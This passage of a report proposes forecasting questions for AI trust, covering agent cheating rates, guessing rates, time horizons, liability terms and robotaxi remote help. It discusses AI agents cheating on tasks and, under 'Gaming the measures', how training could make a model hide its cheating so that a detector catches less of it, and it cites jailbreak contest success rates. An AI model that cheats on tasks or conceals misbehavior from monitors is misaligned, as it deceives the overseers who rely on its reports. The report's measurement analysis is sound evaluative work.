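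A threshold of 2% for all three companies would leave the outcome uncertain. In early December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was already below it, while Claude Fable 5.2 was at about twice the threshold and Gemini 4 Neon at four times. Any threshold hides differences in severity, since an agent that deletes another team's file counts the same as one that takes a harmless shortcut. It also makes 1.9% and 2.1% look like opposite results. Forecasters could recover some of that information by predicting the three rates directly.

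"By 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. Choosing the earlier reading gives this question:

> On 31 December 2027, will Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker show a cheating rate of 2.0% or less for the most expensive listed model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI?

The following rules would accompany it:

- Only models on general sale that day count. The price is the developer's standard price for output, and if two models cost the same, the one with the higher cheating rate counts.
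- If Gray Swan has changed its scenarios, the original 25 decide the answer as long as it still reports them for all three models. Otherwise the current set does.
- Gray Swan's own labels decide which runs are cheating. Runs that it lists as disputed count as cheating, and corrections count until 31 January 2028.
- If the tracker has closed or has no eligible model from one of the companies, three testers named in advance, with no financial ties to the companies or forecasts on the question, choose a substitute test by majority vote. If they find none close enough, the organizers annul the question.

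These rules have drawbacks. Keeping the original scenarios makes results comparable but gives developers more time to train for them, while switching to new ones may change what a 2% rate means. Counting disputed runs as cheating will sometimes penalize an agent for an honest misunderstanding. The substitute test makes annulment less likely, but forecasters must then partly predict what three people will decide.

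Before opening the question, the writer could invent ten hard-to-judge outcomes and ask several people to resolve each one independently. For example, Google might raise a model's price on the last day of the year, or the tracker might show 2.0% while the downloadable data show 2.04%. If people disagree about any case, the writer can still change the rules. Changing them after people have made forecasts would be unfair.

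## Which trust variables could forecasters track?

A question about cheating covers only one part of trust. The ten trust variables in the table below are this report's own proposal. The first four rows concern reliability, the next three oversight burden, and the last three accountability. A variable has high resolvability if anyone can look up its value today and its publisher is likely to keep reporting it. Resolvability is medium if the value is public but the publisher could easily discontinue or change it, and low if nobody publishes it regularly.

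| What is measured (latest value) | Resolution source | How often published | Main way it could mislead | Resolvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-runs success: question families with every answer right (92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra) | Humanity's First Exam leaderboard | One round so far | Easy questions are a weak guide to long tasks | Medium: clear score, but no second round yet |
| 80% time horizon (3.1 hours for Mythos Preview in May 2026) | METR | Irregularly | A new set of tasks or a new curve can change it | Medium: METR skips some models |
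| Guessing rate when the model lacks the answer (4% to 59% for four recent models) | Artificial Analysis | After major releases | It leaves out the questions a model gets right | High: public figure for each model |
| Cheating rate (0.8% to 62.8%) | Gray Swan | After major releases | The detector may miss some cheating | High: public figures and a log of changes |
| Unaided completion of two-to-four-hour research tasks (46%) | OpenAI | Two reports so far | Staff may hand over easier tasks | Medium: OpenAI could stop at any time |
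| Remote staff on duty per vehicle (one for 43 cars) | Waymo | Once, in 2026 | It doesn't show how often cars ask for help | Low: no regular figure |
| Share of code changes a maintainer would merge (no figure) | Cognition, if it adds this to FrontierCode | Not yet | It leaves out the time needed to repair the rest | Low: the current score is a weighted total |
| Critical incidents reported by law, per million users (no figure) | California for incidents, developers for users | Yearly from 2027 | Better reporting looks like more failure | Low: no official count of users |
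| Liability a developer accepts for wrong output (for OpenAI's consumers, $100 or a year's fees) | Developers' standard terms | When terms change | Large customers negotiate private terms | High: dated public text |
| Price of $1 million of cover against AI mistakes (no figure) | A survey of insurers | Not yet | Competition can lower the price | Low: insurers seldom publish prices |

None of the oversight variables gets a high grade, because companies hold the data. Some companies have a good reason to keep it private. Anthropic told METR that its redactions in October were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A detailed record of which research tasks agents can finish alone might also help competitors, so OpenAI could end its series even if the results were good.

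Some of the low grades would be easy to raise. Cognition could report the share of acceptable changes alongside its weighted score, and developers could publish user numbers for the year California's summary covers. The Princeton researchers plan to launch a "reliability index" for agents, according to *New paper*, a blog post about their study. The index would give forecasters a second source on consistency if it reports each metric separately and not only an average.

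Forecasting questions about the 80% time horizon need the most careful wording. METR added results to its page on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026, but the page had nothing newer in August. The values also depend on the method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that published 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, though it can't rule out anything from no increase to 50%. A 20% increase would raise the Mythos Preview figure from 3.1 hours to 3.7, so whether a model passes a 3.5-hour threshold would depend partly on how the curve is fitted. Thresholds at several times the current value are safer.

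### Questions already on forecasting platforms

A few forecasting questions about trust already exist. The clearest, from the drug company Roche, is Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), which asks for the OECD's count in "Healthcare, drugs, and biotechnology" from February through May 2026. It names the source, explains which filter to use and gives the totals for the same months of 2024 (59) and 2025 (103). On the day it opened, forecasters saw a 72.5% chance of a total from 105 to 134 and an 18.5% chance of 135 to 164. They saw only a 2% chance of 165 or more, although a repeat of the previous year's 75% growth would have produced about 180.

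Roche's question doesn't account for exposure, and the OECD's count depends on news coverage. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, found that some themes get a growing share of coverage and others a shrinking one. A drug company worried about its reputation might want to forecast press coverage, but a hospital would learn little about any product from it.

Manifold's play-money market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?* stood at 40% in February 2026. Its creator has described several standards for "fixed" in the comments. One was a product that hallucinates about 1% as often as the original GPT-4. Another was a reputable report of a reduction of at least 95%, which could leave five times as many errors as the first. The creator also set a far stricter standard than either, saying the answer would be "no" if they could copy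 a prompt that followed the definitions and still get a hallucination.

Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave a much higher forecast for a reworded version, with an 85% chance that hallucinations would be roughly fixed by the end of 2028. Under their wording, reliable citation of sources counts as success, and a developer's own benchmark counts as evidence of a hundredfold reduction. The two wordings differ too much to tell whether some of the gap between 40% and 85% reflects real disagreement about the technology.

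Ren and Khoja also gave an 85% chance that AI will write persuasive legal briefs "without hallucinating any cases" by the end of 2027. That forecast needs to specify a number of briefs, such as 300, since almost any current model can write one without a hallucinated case. Their chess forecast is better specified. They gave a 40% chance that, by the end of 2026, AI will be able to judge from video whether a player has broken the rule that a touched piece must move. The system has to miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations, after testers have had ample opportunity to look for videos that fool it.

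Several other questions use METR's time horizons. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* covers 80% reliability during 2026 and stood at 86% in April. METR's May estimate for Mythos Preview appears to meet the threshold. The estimate on Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* is 21 July 2027 for an OpenAI model of about GPT-4.1's scale, based on only two people's forecasts. On Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, forecasters gave a combined 70% to doubling times of less than four and a half months. Its sensible fallback is to use METR's next set of tasks if that set is a clear successor of comparable difficulty.

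Such small numbers of forecasters could be a lasting problem. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* reports that Kalshi, a real-money market, ran weekly questions on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations in 2021. They attracted an average of $8,000 each, too little to make the prices credible. Questions about refund errors are unlikely to attract more interest. Surveys can reach more people, but AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists its survey's subjects as benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion, and doesn't mention failure rates. Hospitals, insurers and regulators may have to pay forecasters to answer the questions they care about.

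### Four specimen questions

The first question pairs a capability threshold with a reliability threshold for the same model. This is useful because a model can lead on capability and still fall short on real tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that top its capability index.

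> On 31 December 2027, will OpenAI's most expensive general-purpose model (a) answer a larger share of AA-Omniscience questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra did in November 2026, and (b) guess on no more than 20% of the questions it does not answer correctly?

The organizers resolve both parts using Artificial Analysis's published results. The exposure is the full set of test questions, run at the model's highest effort setting. If the firm has changed the test questions, the new results count only if it has also retested GPT-6.2 Astra on them. If it hasn't, the organizers annul the forecasting question.

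Suppose a hospital is considering a model to answer nurses' questions about medicines.

| More correct answers? | Guesses on 20% or less? | What the hospital could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A trial is worthwhile, with a pharmacist checking a sample of answers |
| Yes | No | The model knows more, but a pharmacist still has to check every answer |
| No | Yes | The model could help if a pharmacist has time for the questions it declines |
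| No | No | There is no new reason to change current practice |

GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59%, so the second part requires a large improvement. Forecasters should give a probability for each of the four rows, because separate forecasts of 80% for (a) and 40% for (b) would leave the chance of both anywhere between 20% and 40%. The hospital would also have to test the model on its own questions, since how well a model does on general knowledge is only a rough guide to how well it does on drug doses.

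The second question compares average performance with a weak spot.

> In its last report of 2027 on research acceleration, will OpenAI state that its agents complete, without human intervention, (a) at least 75% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and (b) at least 50% of tasks that involve writing code to run finished models for users?

The report must appear between 1 July and 31 December 2027 and cover all the tasks that researchers gave to agents over at least a month, except those with uncertain outcomes. If OpenAI publishes only one of the figures, the organizers resolve only that part of the question. If it publishes neither, they annul the question.

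Some insurers sell cover for AI tools that perform worse than expected. If both answers are "yes", an insurer might reasonably charge similar prices for both kinds of work. If only the average passes, one price would be a mistake, because customers with the harder work would be the most eager to buy. A pass on (b) alone would be unusual, and a reason to check whether the mix of tasks had changed. If both fail, the insurer could require human review as a condition of cover. The insurer should treat even two passes as optimistic, because few of its customers will know the agents as well as OpenAI's staff do.

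The third question is about who pays.

> On 31 December 2027, will the standard business terms of Anthropic, Google or OpenAI require the company to compensate a customer for financial losses caused by false output, up to a limit of at least $10,000, even if the customer paid the company less than that in the previous year?

The answer depends on the terms on each company's website, and the organizers save a copy that day. The exposure is one year of use by one American customer who accepts the standard terms. If the wording is unclear, three lawyers named in advance decide by majority vote. A company with no public terms counts as promising nothing.

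If the answer is "yes", an insurer might recover some of what it pays out, so it could charge less. If the answer is "no", a hospital on standard terms should expect to bear most losses itself or buy separate cover. A promise can still be worth little if the developer disputes every claim. Forecasters could also estimate what share of claims the company paid, but no public source currently exists to check their answers.

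The last question is conditional, because the figure will probably stay secret unless a government demands it.

> If California or the federal government adopts a rule by 31 December 2027 that makes robotaxi companies report how often their cars request remote help, will Waymo report fewer than one request per 20 driverless miles for the first half of 2028?

The agency's published figures, based on its own definition of a request, determine the answer. The deadline is 31 December 2028. The organizers annul the question if there is no such rule or if the agency does not publish the figures.

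Waymo's cars now drive more than four million miles a week. One request for every 20 miles would mean over 200,000 requests a week, with at most three and a half minutes of staff time for each. If requests are less frequent than that, a regulator could treat remote agents mainly as a backup and concentrate on emergencies such as power cuts. If they are more frequent, the agents are part of ordinary driving, and their training, working hours and internet connections deserve the same attention as the software.

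The regulator could use a second forecast, of whether any government will adopt the rule, to judge how likely the conditional question is to get an answer. The conditional forecast doesn't measure the rule's effect, because governments are most likely to act after a serious accident. A forecaster might expect more requests if the rule is adopted because adoption suggests an accident has already happened, not because the rule would cause them.

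### Gaming the measures

Developers will train for any score that customers watch. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which helps, but a developer can write similar scenarios. A model might also learn to hide its cheating. Suppose an agent cheats in 5% of runs and the detector catches 80% of those, so the published rate is 4%. If training made the cheating subtler and the detector caught only 40%, the published rate would fall to 2% even though the agent still cheated in 5% of runs.

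The American standards agency NIST cautions that its counts of cheating reflect what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. UK AISI estimated how much cheating its automated monitor missed by comparing its results with examples people had found by hand. If testers repeated that comparison for every new model and published the results, forecasters could adjust the reported cheating rates for missed cases.

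This objection seriously limits the proposal, especially for cheating and unaided completion. The guessing rate is less vulnerable, because training a model to decline more often does reduce its wrong answers. If the model also declines questions it could have answered, the loss will show up in part (a) of the first specimen question. Contract terms are even harder to game, because a company can't improve its result without accepting more liability, although it can hide exceptions in the small print.

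### Failures too rare to forecast

The worst failures may be too rare for us to learn whether forecasts of them were good. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* defines such an event carefully, counting each death as $10 million of damage and excluding ordinary software bugs. But if one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance each year and another gives it 4%, the chance of 20 years without one is 82% under the first forecast and 44% under the second. Even 20 years without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence about which forecaster was right.

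Forecasters could predict smaller failures and use those predictions to estimate how many severe ones to expect. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. A language model classed 618 as significant, meaning they took real effort to recover from, and 121 as severe. The reports are unverified, people probably post about dramatic failures more readily than dull ones, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents did. The ratio of about five significant failures to each severe one is therefore an unreliable basis for a forecast.

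Even a reliable ratio of serious to minor failures can change when a machine takes over from people. Among human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or a death. At that rate, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but three were. The human ratio overestimated the harm in this case. An AI agent could just as well remove most small mistakes and leave the large ones, and a forecaster who extrapolated from the small mistakes would then underestimate the danger.

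This is the most serious of the four objections. The ten variables can help an insurer price common claims, but they can't help it decide how much money to set aside for a catastrophe.

### Ceilings and catastrophic risk

For misuse, a model's worst behavior matters more than its average behavior. In Gray Swan's contests, where people try to break models' safeguards, about 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once. Anyone who tracked only the success rate per attempt would underestimate how many attackers get through.

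The second figure can't be calculated from the first either. Participants made about 1,260 attempts each on average. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who made that many would almost certainly have succeeded. Many participants probably made far fewer attempts, and some models were much easier to break than others, with success rates in the November contest ranging from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt. Forecasters who care about attacks should therefore ask directly what share of skilled attackers will succeed within a fixed number of attempts.

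The objection is correct about misuse, which is a reason to keep asking about a model's peak performance. But it doesn't weaken the case for the variables in the table. A hospital choosing an assistant for its nurses, for example, has little use for the model's best performance in 1,000 attempts.

### Questions that progress overtakes

Fast progress could make these questions useless before they resolve. METR already warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May. Cotra notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed how noisy that estimate was, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR has since added longer tasks, but those may also become too short to measure newer models reliably.

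Progress might make these questions unnecessary. In *New paper*, the Princeton researchers calculate that agents would reach 100% reliability in three years if the linear trend in their overall score continued. They don't expect this, because they think, as Karpathy does, that each additional nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) is about as hard to gain as the last. They also argue that unpredictable errors stop mattering in high-stakes work only at success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach those rates.

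If they are right, the variables will remain useful for years, but individual thresholds won't. The best model had already beaten a 2% cheating rate when that rate was used as an example in December 2026. Deadlines of about a year would help, and so would asking when a failure rate will halve instead of when it will pass a fixed percentage. When a test changes, its publisher could follow Costa's advice and run the old and new versions on the same models, chosen from across the earlier range of scores. Accountability variables, such as liability clauses and insurance premiums, need less of this maintenance because they have no maximum score for a better model to reach.
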